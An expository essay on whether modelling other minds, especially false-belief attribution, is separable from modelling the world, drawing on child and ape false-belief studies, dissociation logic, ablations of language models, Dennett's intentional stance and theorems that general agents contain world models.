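# Is modelling other minds separable from modelling the world?

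## What would it mean to separate modelling minds from modelling the world?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions to others, and to use them to predict what those others will do. One part of it, belief attribution, is representing what another agent takes to be true, whether or not it is. People rely on belief attribution all the time, and some AI systems now pass the standard tests for it. It is an open question how closely this ability is connected to the rest of what an agent knows, and whether someone could remove it from a capable person or machine without making that agent's predictions about everything else worse.

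In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave language models two versions of a story about a food truck. In the first, Alice sees a truck selling tacos on Elm Avenue, plans to come back for a plate later, and drives on until she can no longer see it. Bob, the owner, then drives the truck to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck, and the answer is Elm Avenue, since she did not see it leave. In the second version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where the photograph shows the truck, and the answer is again Elm Avenue.

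Alice's story is a false-belief task, in which someone moves an object unseen and the subject must say where the absent person will look for it. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the design in 1983 to test children. Deborah Zaitchik's matched false-photograph task (1990) uses an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief. Both tasks need controls. In the version that *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* describes, a child gets credit for the belief answer only if she can also say where the object was at the beginning and where it is now. Many experimenters also add true versions, in which Alice watches the truck move or the photographer arrives after it has moved. Without these versions, a subject who always named the first location would get full marks.

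The photograph and belief tasks are not perfectly matched. Arora, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, point out that the "false" photograph accurately records an earlier scene, whereas Alice's belief is wrong about where the truck is now. They describe a closer control, in which an ice-cream vendor's sign points to the lake, but the van goes to the town hall and nobody changes the sign. Someone who passes the photograph task but fails the belief task may therefore have trouble with minds in particular, or with anything that misrepresents the present. All three stories do involve divergence, a mismatch between the content of a representation and how things now are.

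A world model is internal information that an agent can use to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Alice is part of those surroundings, so modelling her mind is, taken literally, part of modelling the world. The question must then be whether modelling minds is separable from modelling the rest of the world. Some AI researchers draw this boundary by definition. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) gives an agent a physical world model for the external world and a "mental world model" for the mental states of users and other agents. These definitions don't establish whether a working agent would have two separate parts.

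### Four senses of "separable"

The informational sense concerns whether a prediction task requires information about beliefs, not how the predictor works internally. Let E be an event, F the facts the predictor already has, and B what some agent believes. Beliefs are informationally separable from the prediction of E if adding B doesn't change the probability of E, so that P(E | F, B) = P(E | F). When E is a stone hitting the ground and F includes its height and speed, the equation holds. When E is Alice turning into Elm Avenue and F is a map of where every vehicle in town now stands, the equation fails, because a prediction from the map alone would pick the wrong street. If F also includes a full history of what Alice has seen, B may add nothing, since the history already determines what she believes.

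Architectural separability means that different parts of the system model minds and model the world. Separability by removal means that someone could disable belief attribution without impairing the rest of the system. Researchers test this in language models by ablation, in which they disable chosen parts of the model by zeroing or replacing their activity, then see which abilities get worse. Requiring no impairment at all is a strict standard, and real results come in degrees. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), disabling the neurons that mattered most for a social-reasoning task reduced accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on non-social tasks.

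Modelling minds and modelling the world are separable in learning if a system could acquire one ability without the other. Whether they are separable in this sense can differ from whether one could be removed without the other. A child might have to learn to reason about outdated facts before she can reason about outdated beliefs, yet a stroke in adulthood could still destroy one ability and spare the other.

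A system can model minds and the world in separate parts and still need information from both to make a reliable forecast. In *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI world models and found that researchers almost always build physical and social prediction as separate projects. City traffic, for example, can easily be split into one program for the vehicles and another for the drivers. But they argue that a forecast from the vehicle program alone will be unreliable, because stressed drivers and drivers who ignore social norms change how the cars move.

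The answer also depends on how much of theory of mind is tested. Han and colleagues used nine social tasks, only two of them about beliefs or goals. Sahin and colleagues tested belief attribution alone, and found that largely the same attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) handle beliefs, photographs and copied variables in computer code. Theory of mind as a whole could be fairly separable from physics while belief attribution is hard to separate from keeping track of other outdated representations.

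### A dependence that probably runs one way

To attribute a false belief to Alice, a system must represent the facts she is wrong about, but it can predict how a stone will fall without representing anyone's beliefs. If this is right, a system might lose the ability to attribute beliefs and still model the world, but it could hardly keep attributing beliefs after losing its world model.

The formal account in *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) shows how a model of minds depends on a model of the world. It represents a social situation as a graph, with nodes for agents, nodes for states of the world (including states that are not actual) and labelled arrows for attitudes such as belief and desire. Alice's false belief is an arrow from Alice to "truck on Elm Avenue". The truck's nodes would remain if Alice were deleted, but her arrow would have nowhere to end if the truck's nodes were deleted.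 *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly treats an AI system's physical world model as more fundamental than its mental one, which may emerge within later generations of the physical model. This is a view about how to classify systems, not an experimental finding.

A subject can predict that Alice will drive to Elm Avenue without knowing the truck's present location, which matters only for recognising that she is wrong. But the subject must know what she saw on Elm Avenue and that she has seen nothing relevant since. That still requires the history of objects, places and lines of sight, which is all part of the world model.

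Modelling the world may also depend on modelling minds. An agent can learn how stones fall by watching them, without considering anyone's beliefs, but if it learns from what people write, it has to allow for writers who are mistaken. Beliefs could therefore matter to how the agent learns physics, even if they play no part in the physics it learns. That would limit separability in learning but not in the other senses.

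The asymmetry also affects how to score general prediction, meaning prediction across all subjects. Some events depend on what someone believes, such as which street Alice turns into, or how many tacos Bob sells to customers who expected him on Elm Avenue. If an agent was predicting these events by attributing beliefs, removing that ability must make its predictions worse. This follows from what removal means, so it isn't evidence about separability. We can test whether the harm spreads only by scoring predictions of events that don't depend on anyone's beliefs.

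A single overall score can hide the difference between damage limited to predictions that depend on beliefs and mild damage to all predictions. Suppose that one test event in five depends on a belief, and that removal lowers accuracy on those events from 90% to 50% but leaves it at 90% on the rest. Overall accuracy drops from 90% to 82%, which looks like mild damage to all predictions.

Events are hard to sort by whether they depend on what someone thinks, because the answer varies with how far ahead the forecast looks and what it takes as given. A stone that frost loosens from a cliff falls regardless of what anyone thinks. If Alice throws a stone into a pond because she believes nobody is swimming there, the stone's motion depends on her belief until it leaves her hand, but not afterwards. Zhang and colleagues make the related observation that physical world models are good at predicting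 how a system will evolve under given actions but bad at predicting which actions people will choose.

### What damage can show

Much of the evidence on separability comes from damage, either injury in people or ablation in machines. A dissociation occurs when damage impairs one ability and spares another. It is double when another patient, or another damaged copy of a model, shows the reverse pattern. The invented scores below are percentages of correct answers, and guessing between the two streets would score 50.

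| Case | Where the damage lies (hidden from the tester) | False-belief stories | False-photograph stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | nowhere | 96 | 96 |
| A | a part that serves only beliefs | 58 | 95 |
| B | a part that serves only photographs | 94 | 60 |
| C | a part that serves both, mild damage | 70 | 93 |
| D | the same shared part, severe damage | 62 | 54 |

Case A is a single dissociation, which does not by itself show that beliefs have a part of their own. Case C looks much the same to the tester, but its damage is to a part that serves both tasks. If the belief stories are harder, they suffer first when the shared part weakens. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, compare it with walking and running. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, because running demands more of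 the same body.

Case B does badly on photographs and well on beliefs, which rules out the explanation that belief stories are simply the harder test of one shared ability. But damage to one shared part can also produce opposite patterns in two patients. C does better on photographs than on beliefs and D does the reverse, because photograph scores hold up under mild damage and then collapse, while belief scores drop early and level off. C still beats D on both tasks, whereas A beats B on photographs and B beats A on beliefs. The philosopher Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), draws on the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice to identify this crossover between patients as the pattern that avoids the artefact.

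To prove this, suppose both scores depend on a single resource r, and neither falls as r rises. If A beats B on photographs, A must have more r than B. Then A does at least as well as B on beliefs, which contradicts the crossover. Schmidt and Biafora (2023) use the same kind of argument about visual awareness in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*. They argue that if one measure rises across conditions while another falls, the two cannot both be monotonically increasing functions of a single source.

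A double dissociation can rule out a single shared resource without showing that each task has its own dedicated part. Davies describes a system of two components that both serve both tasks, where one task depends more on the first component and the other more on the second. Partial damage to each component can produce a double dissociation. Chater and Ganis systematically damaged a simple memory circuit of seven logic gates, which can either repeat a stream of letters as it arrives or hold on to a single letter. Five of the lesions abolished only repeating, nine abolished only holding, and sixteen abolished both. Either ability could therefore be lost without the other, even though the circuit has no separate part for each. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate components by inference to the best available explanation, and can favour one theory over another but never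 prove it.

Brain damage can also test a claim of one-way dependence, and Davies recounts a case from memory research. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory by way of short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this model well: after surgery on his temporal lobes, he had normal short-term memory but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The model ruled out the reverse pattern, in which short-term memory is impaired but new long-term memories form normally. Elizabeth Warrington then came across that pattern in patient KF, who after a head injury could recall only the first of two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. When she first told Shallice about KF, he said this was theoretically impossible.

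The claim that modelling beliefs depends on modelling facts, but not the reverse, could be refuted in the same way. It allows for an agent that keeps track of the truck but not of Alice, and rules out one that reliably predicts where Alice will look without being able to track where objects are or have been. The usual scoring of the false-belief task would miss such an agent, because a child who gets either control question about the facts wrong receives no credit for the belief answer. Finding a counterexample would require checking the belief answers of the children who failed those control questions.

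## Can behaviour be predicted without attributing beliefs?

An agent that couldn't attribute beliefs could still predict that Alice will drive to Elm Avenue if it had another way to work this out. In principle, it could calculate her route from the state of every particle in Alice and her car. A less demanding option would be to use rules that predict what she will do next directly from what an onlooker can observe, such as where she was and which way she faced.

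### Dennett's Martian

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

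Dennett's main rule for working out an agent's beliefs is to assume it believes every truth that matters to it and that its experience has made available. On its own, this rule never attributes a false belief. Dennett says each false belief needs a special history, made up mainly of true beliefs. For example, Alice's false belief about the truck depends partly on her true belief about where she saw it.

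Dennett then claims, more boldly, that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably across many situations really is a believer. This seems to count too many things as believers. Someone could predict that a lectern will stay put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy gives us no predictions about it that we didn't already have. But that reply seems to make belief depend on who is predicting, and the philosopher Robert Nozick developed this objection with a thought experiment. Suppose Martians were so good at physics that they could predict people's behaviour in full detail without the intentional stance, as an engineer can predict a thermostat's. Would people then not be believers from the Martians' point of view?

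Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in the world they are observing. In his example, a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, including other people's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. The Martians miss the pattern if they don't see that these are all ways of placing the same order.

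In another example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. They hear her say that the caller is coming home with the boss within the hour, and ask him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating what happens at every junction, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles away. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

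Dennett admits a serious flaw in this story, which is that a Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He allows that the Martians might fail to recognise people as believers, but thinks they must have the concept of belief, because they would apply it to themselves when they theorise and communicate. So the Martian isn't an example of an intelligent predictor with no theory of mind.

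A further objection is that the Martian doesn't seem to miss any predictions. He could calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with a different finger, repeat this for a million variations, and find that the market responds identically each time. He lacks only a short description of what those cases have in common. Dennett's examples therefore make a good case that predictors with limited time and information need the intentional stance, but a weaker case that all prediction requires it.

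In the informational sense of separability, Alice's belief adds nothing to what the Martian knows, because a complete physical description of Alice already includes whatever brain state makes her drive to Elm Avenue. The Martian therefore has the information in her belief, but in a form that no real agent could collect or use.

### Rules about behaviour

Animals can't predict each other by calculating what their particles will do, but they might use rules about behaviour. In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Dennett and two other philosophers replied that experimenters should test whether chimpanzees attribute false beliefs to others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024). If two chimpanzees both know where the food is, one can use its own knowledge to predict where the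 other will go, without attributing knowledge or beliefs to it.

The best-known early evidence concerned seeing rather than believing. In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues released a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee into a room with food, some of it hidden from the dominant by barriers. The subordinates preferred the hidden food. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued that a chimpanzee could make the same choice without knowing this, by tracking the line from the dominant's eyes to the food and applying a rule that dominants go for food on that line. An animal can only work out what another sees from cues of this sort, so it seems that responses to the cues alone could explain the results of any test of mind-reading. Researchers call this the logical problem.

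Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk describe two rival systems in *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* (2004). One represents only behaviour, while the other also interprets that behaviour in terms of mental states. On Povinelli and Vonk's account, mind-reading depends on behaviour-reading but not the reverse. They allow that the behaviour system can draw general patterns from many specific cases and calculate what others are likely to do, so an animal with only that system could still predict behaviour very well.

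The strongest challenge from ape research came from Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016). They showed videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their gaze. In one video, a man watches someone in an ape costume, called King Kong, hide in one of two haystacks. King Kong then moves to the other haystack, either while the man is watching or after he has left. While the man is away, King Kong leaves the scene. The man then returns and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks, and the researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first. A second experiment used a stolen stone and two boxes.

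This design rules out several simple strategies. King Kong and the stone are gone by the end, so an ape can't succeed by looking at the object's real location. If the man saw the move, he should search the second hiding place, and if he missed it, he should search the first. An ape that always looked at the first hiding place, or always at the second, would be right in only one of these conditions. The apes also never saw the man search while he was mistaken, so they couldn't learn the answer during the experiment.

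In the haystack experiment, 30 of the 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where he falsely believed King Kong to be. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. In the box experiment, 22 of 30 apes looked at a box, and 17 of those 22 looked first at the expected one. Guessing would match or exceed that result less than 2% of the time. For the 29 apes that took part in both experiments, the combined probability of getting such results by guessing was 0.001. This is good evidence of a tendency in the group, but each ape contributed at most two first looks, so we can't tell from the study how reliably any one ape anticipates mistakes.

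Krupenye and colleagues accept that an ape could produce these results by following the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. They think such rules do not easily explain the full range of evidence about apes, including a test in which chimpanzees seemed to use their own experience of an opaque-looking object to infer whether others could see through it.

Researchers have since had trouble reproducing the infant experiment on which the ape study was modelled. According to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, the original reported data from 20 infants aged 25 months, most of whom looked where the mistaken agent would reach. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce the effect in 48 two- and three-year-olds, and failed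 again in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. The two-lab attempt also failed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These failures give reason to doubt anticipatory looking as a measure, but they don't show that the ape result was a fluke. Apes also passed a test that didn't rely on anticipatory looking, in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017).

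In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test meant to rule out explanations based on behaviour rules. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that differ on the outside only in the colour of their frames. It would then have to predict what someone else wearing them could see, without having watched anyone act while wearing them. Versions with boxes for chimpanzees and peepholes for ravens gave positive results, whereas *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative one. But Kristin Andrews argues in *Snipping or Editing?* (2016) that a chimpanzee could pass even the original goggles test without thinking about sight. If the opaque pair had blue frames, the chimpanzee might learn only that it can't do things while wearing the blue goggles, and expect others wearing them to be equally helpless.

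### One variable in place of many rules

The psychologist Andrew Whiten, in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), points out that even people must infer what someone thinks from behaviour and its setting. He therefore treats mind-reading as a special kind of behaviour-reading, distinguished by its use of an intervening variable, a single internal state that many different cues can set and many different predictions draw on. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, describe this as the closest thing the field has to a criterion that both sides could accept.

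Suppose Alice could come to believe that the truck is on Elm Avenue in five ways. She might see it there, hear its jingle, smell the frying, read Bob's sign or get a message from a friend. Suppose the belief also affects four things she might do: drive there, send a colleague there, say the truck is there when asked, and show surprise if the street is empty. A predictor that links cues directly to behaviours needs a separate rule for each pairing, or 5 × 4 = 20 rules. A predictor with a variable for where Alice thinks the truck is needs nine links, five from the cues to the variable and four from the variable to the behaviours. In general, n cues and m behaviours need n × m separate rules, but only n + m links through a shared variable.

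The shared variable reduces the number of links only when (n − 1)(m − 1) is greater than 1. With two cues and two behaviours, each system needs four links. With a single behaviour to predict, the variable needs one more link than the rules do. So a test that measures only where a subject expects someone to search, as the ape study did, gives no reason by itself to prefer the variable as simpler. The variable's advantage in simplicity comes from looking across many experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that Penn and Povinelli would need at least nine separate rules to cover the chimpanzee results available in 2007.

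The two systems also learn differently, which could show up in their behaviour. If Bob starts posting his location online, a predictor with separate rules has to learn four new rules, one for each thing Alice might do. A predictor with the shared variable has to learn only that the posts affect where Alice thinks the truck is, and all four predictions then change together.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, analyses when observations can favour one system over the other. If researchers record one situation and one response, the data can't reveal how many internal steps lie between them. With two responses they may be able to tell. Call the situation S and the responses R1 and R2. If S produces each response by a separate route, then in a given situation one response carries no information about the other:

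P(R1 and R2 | S) = P(R1 | S) × P(R2 | S)

If both responses depend on a shared internal state that S doesn't fully determine, they will usually stay correlated even when S is held fixed.

Sober applies this to two experiments with chimpanzees that were trying to steal food from a human competitor. The chimpanzees preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel over a transparent one, and to use a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. He proposes giving the same animals both tasks, one right after the other. Suppose that half the time a chimpanzee considers what its competitor will notice, and then chooses correctly with 90% probability. Otherwise it guesses. Overall, it will succeed on each task 70% of the time. If the same consideration guides both choices, it will succeed on both tasks 53% of the time (half of 0.9² plus half of 0.5²). If separate rules guide them, it will succeed on both 49% of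 the time (0.7²). Reliably detecting this small difference would take a little over 200 pairs of trials.

A correlation wouldn't show that the shared state concerns minds, either. An animal that was alert on some days and drowsy on others would also tend to pass or fail both tasks together. Andrews objects that a behaviour-reader could have a unifying concept too, such as detection. Detection doesn't require a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee could learn that it loses food whenever a competitor detects its approach, whether through a clear tunnel or because of a noisy door. It would then show the same correlation as a chimpanzee that understood that the competitor notices. Sober's test can therefore provide evidence against a collection of unconnected rules, but it can't distinguish one unifying concept from another.

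Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* (2009) rewards economy in another way, using the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model fitted to old data will predict new data. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the old data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. If each link in the truck example counts as one parameter, the model with separate rules has 11 more parameters than the model with a shared variable. To score equally well, it would have to make the data about 60,000 times more probable.

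However, this criterion compares scientists' models of the animal, and a simpler model of a chimpanzee doesn't necessarily describe what happens inside it. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck argues in *Using causal models to think about mindreading* that such criteria explain why intervening variables are useful but don't provide a way to test for them. In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015), she instead applies the criterion to the chimpanzee's own model of other chimpanzees. An animal with limited experience will often predict new cases better if it has to estimate nine quantities from that experience rather than 20. An intervening variable would therefore be useful to the animal itself, which suggests that a good predictor might acquire one without anyone designing it to.

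### What a predictor loses by ignoring what Alice saw

We can calculate how much predictive accuracy is lost by leaving out Alice's perspective in a simple version of the truck story. The truck starts the day on Elm Avenue or Juniper Lane with equal probability. Bob moves it to the other street on half of all days, and Alice sees half of these moves. She always searches where she last saw the truck, because she believes it is still there. She is therefore wrong about its location on a quarter of days.

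A predictor that knows only where the truck is now should expect Alice to go there with probability 0.75 and to the other street with probability 0.25. Information theory measures its uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(0.25) = −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits

More information about the truck helps, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty until the predictor also knows what Alice saw.

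| What the predictor knows | Best guess correct | Uncertainty per search |
|---|---|---|
| Where the truck is now | 75% | 0.81 bits |
| Where it started and where it is now | 75% | 0.50 bits |
| Both of those, and whether Alice saw any move | 100% | 0 bits |
| Only where Alice last saw it | 100% | 0 bits |

Someone who knows where the truck started and where it is now can predict where Alice will search on every day the truck stayed put, but has only a 50% chance of being right on days it moved. So even the truck's whole history doesn't make Alice's searches informationally separable from her belief.

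Suppose that searches like Alice's make up 1% of the events an agent has to predict, and that the agent loses only its ability to track what people last saw. Its average loss, in bits of surprise per event, rises by 0.01 × 0.81, or about 0.008 bits. If the average was around one bit before, it has risen by less than 1%. Yet the agent's best guess is now the wrong street on every day when Alice is mistaken. Those days account for only one event in 400, so overall accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

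Scoring the searches separately would reveal the damage, because the agent's loss on them would rise from zero to 0.81 bits. Averaging also affects learning, because an agent rewarded only for a low average loss gains very little from learning to predict mistaken people when they are rare in the training data.

### Is "where she last saw it" a belief by another name?

The predictor in the last row of the table never uses the word "belief". It stores a record that links Alice, the truck and Elm Avenue. The record stays the same when Bob moves the truck without Alice seeing, and changes when she sees the truck somewhere else. The predictor therefore represents a location that guides Alice's search even when the truck is elsewhere, and keeps that location separate from the facts, although critics of the ape study would call this a behaviour rule.

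The philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly call notes of this kind "registrations" and treat them as the core of a minimal theory of mind that people may share with apes and some birds. A contributor to The Brains Blog's symposium on their proposal objects that an animal could track registrations through combinations of observable cues, so calling them states doesn't take us beyond behaviour-reading. That is true, but equally true of beliefs, as Whiten's remark about telepathy implies. Penn and Povinelli themselves conceded something close to this in 2007. As Andrews quotes them, they would accept that an animal represents a mental state if it could treat outwardly different behaviours with the same mental cause as instances of one abstract class.

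The rule fails when Alice believes the truck is somewhere other than where she last saw it. If she last saw it on Elm Avenue but Bob texts her that he has moved to Juniper Lane, she will drive to Juniper Lane, while a predictor that follows the rule literally will expect her on Elm Avenue. A designer could extend the rule to cover what Alice has been told, but would have to extend it again to cover what she infers, for example from knowing that Bob always parks on Juniper Lane on Fridays. Each extension lets more kinds of evidence change the note, until it changes whenever Alice's opinion about the truck's location does. By then the predictor is attributing beliefs about location, even if its designer doesn't call the note a belief.

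Even with a fully repaired note, a predictor could do worse than a person. Suppose Bob repaints the truck and Alice drives past it without recognising it. A registration links her to the truck itself, so a predictor that relies on registrations will predict that she returns to that street for tacos. A person would realise that she saw the truck but doesn't know it was Bob's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a limit of the minimal system, along with its inability to represent beliefs about other beliefs.

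So a predictor that records where Alice last saw an object is attributing beliefs to her, but only beliefs about locations that come from seeing. That is enough for the standard false-belief task, so an experimenter who disabled the rest of an agent's theory of mind might see no drop in its score. The agent could also store what Alice last saw in the same way as what a photograph shows or what a sign used to point to, without reserving any part of its architecture for minds.

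## Does general competence force an agent to track what others believe?

A designer can give an agent a record of where Alice last saw the truck, but an agent that has to learn will probably form such a record only if it helps with the agent's tasks. Several researchers have tried to prove what any agent that performs well must contain, whatever its design or training.

The influential good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) was an early attempt to show that competence requires a model. Its title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the proof shows only, under strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must act deterministically. A regulator that does the same thing in every situation could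 meet that description. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different version, in which an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to what it senses. But the model may be trivial, and it depends on the observer's choice of interpretation, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. So neither theorem shows that an agent must keep track of anything in particular.

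### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. They mean that someone who only sets the agent goals and watches its choices could work out how the environment responds to each action.

The method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an experimenter wants to find out how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. She asks for 100 pushes, and the robot must commit beforehand to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot will choose "more" when k is small and "at most" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 30, she can infer that the door opens on roughly 30% of pushes, even though the robot never reports this figure.

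Formally, let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals the agent must complete in order. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. An experimenter can then calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, and its error satisfies

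|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.053 at depth 201, so an agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know that the event ever happens.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an experimenter can learn nothing about P from an optimal agent whose goals all concern the next step. The range of the agent's goals affects how much an observer can learn too. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated that observing an agent that is optimal for a single reward function gives N log₂ M bits of information about an unknown environment with N states and M actions.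 For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment would take 1,900 independent probabilities.

When Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment of that size, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

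The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which makes it hard to apply to hidden beliefs. The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. If it includes Alice's belief, the agent can see that belief directly without having to infer it. If it leaves her belief out, her next turn depends on something outside the state, and the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and colleagues accept that it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

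They do suggest that a world model acquired through simple navigation tasks could support social cognition, so evolution would not have needed social pressures to produce it. This may be right, but a model of an environment with only one agent contains no other agent's beliefs. The theorem shows at most that such an agent has some of the knowledge it would use to attribute beliefs.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, and it may observe the state only partially or unreliably. But δ must now be below one half, because otherwise the agent could choose between the two goals at random and its choices would reveal nothing.

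Cifuentes explains a limit of this result, which means it doesn't show that an agent must track a particular person's hidden beliefs. The goals refer to the true states, including those the agent can't see. In the proof, an optimal agent commits to one of the two outcomes and then moves at random. It has to know which outcome is more likely, but it never has to know where it is, and it can achieve a goal without realising it. An agent like this might know how often people come to hold false beliefs but be unable to tell whether Alice holds one today, which is what the false-belief task requires. Cifuentes adds that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, the probabilities would make no difference to what the agent should do.

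### Prediction as a two-way bet

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) defines success by what the agent will observe, and asks what the agent's memory must contain for it to succeed. In each task, an experimenter names a sequence of actions and an event, such as "wait ten minutes, and Alice's car turns into Elm Avenue". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, the actions are carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly.

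Let p be the probability of the event given the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The margin m is the distance between p and one half. The better bet therefore wins with probability ½ + m, and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its overall probability of success is

V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw

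Regret, written δ, is the fraction of the best achievable success that the agent loses:

δ = 1 − V / (½ + m) = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose the event has a 90% chance of happening, so that m = 0.4, and the agent's regret is 0.05. Then 4m/(1 + 2m) is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.889, and w is 0.05/0.889, or about 0.056, so the agent bets the right way about 94% of the time. If the event has only a 55% chance, the agent can bet the wrong way 27.5% of the time with the same regret, because a wrong bet on a close call adds little to it. Low regret is therefore good evidence that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but poor evidence about how it handles close calls.

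This reasoning works even if the agent does badly on some bets. If its average regret is 0.05, and half of its bets have a margin of at least 0.4, then it makes the wrong choice on at most about 11% of those high-margin bets. But Nayebi requires that the confident predictions sometimes go one way and sometimes the other. Otherwise an agent could succeed by always betting the same way, just as a regulator that never varies its behaviour can satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem.

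Nayebi then uses these bets to show what an agent has to remember. Two histories can end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, because the event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it must bet for the event with the same probability in both cases, so its probabilities of betting wrongly add up to one. Its average regret across the pair is then at least half of 0.889, or about 0.44. An agent with low average regret on such pairs must therefore be in different memory states after the two histories in most of them.

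### Two histories that differ only in what a bystander saw

No other agents appear in Nayebi's proof, so applying it to Alice is an inference from the theorem. Suppose the agent watches Bob move the truck from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. In one history Alice watches too, while in the other she has already driven away. An hour later the agent sees the same scene in either case, with the truck on Juniper Lane and Alice out of sight. It must bet on whether she will drive to Elm Avenue for tacos. Say the probability that she will is 90% if she missed the move and 10% if she saw it.

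In the example above, an agent that remembers where the truck is, but not whether Alice saw it move, wins half of these bets on average, when it could have won 90%. If its regret on these bets is 0.05, it can't have forgotten what Alice saw in more than about 11% of cases. An agent whose success depends on Alice's next move must therefore remember something about what she saw. If none of its tasks depends on what she saw, the theorem doesn't force it to remember. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

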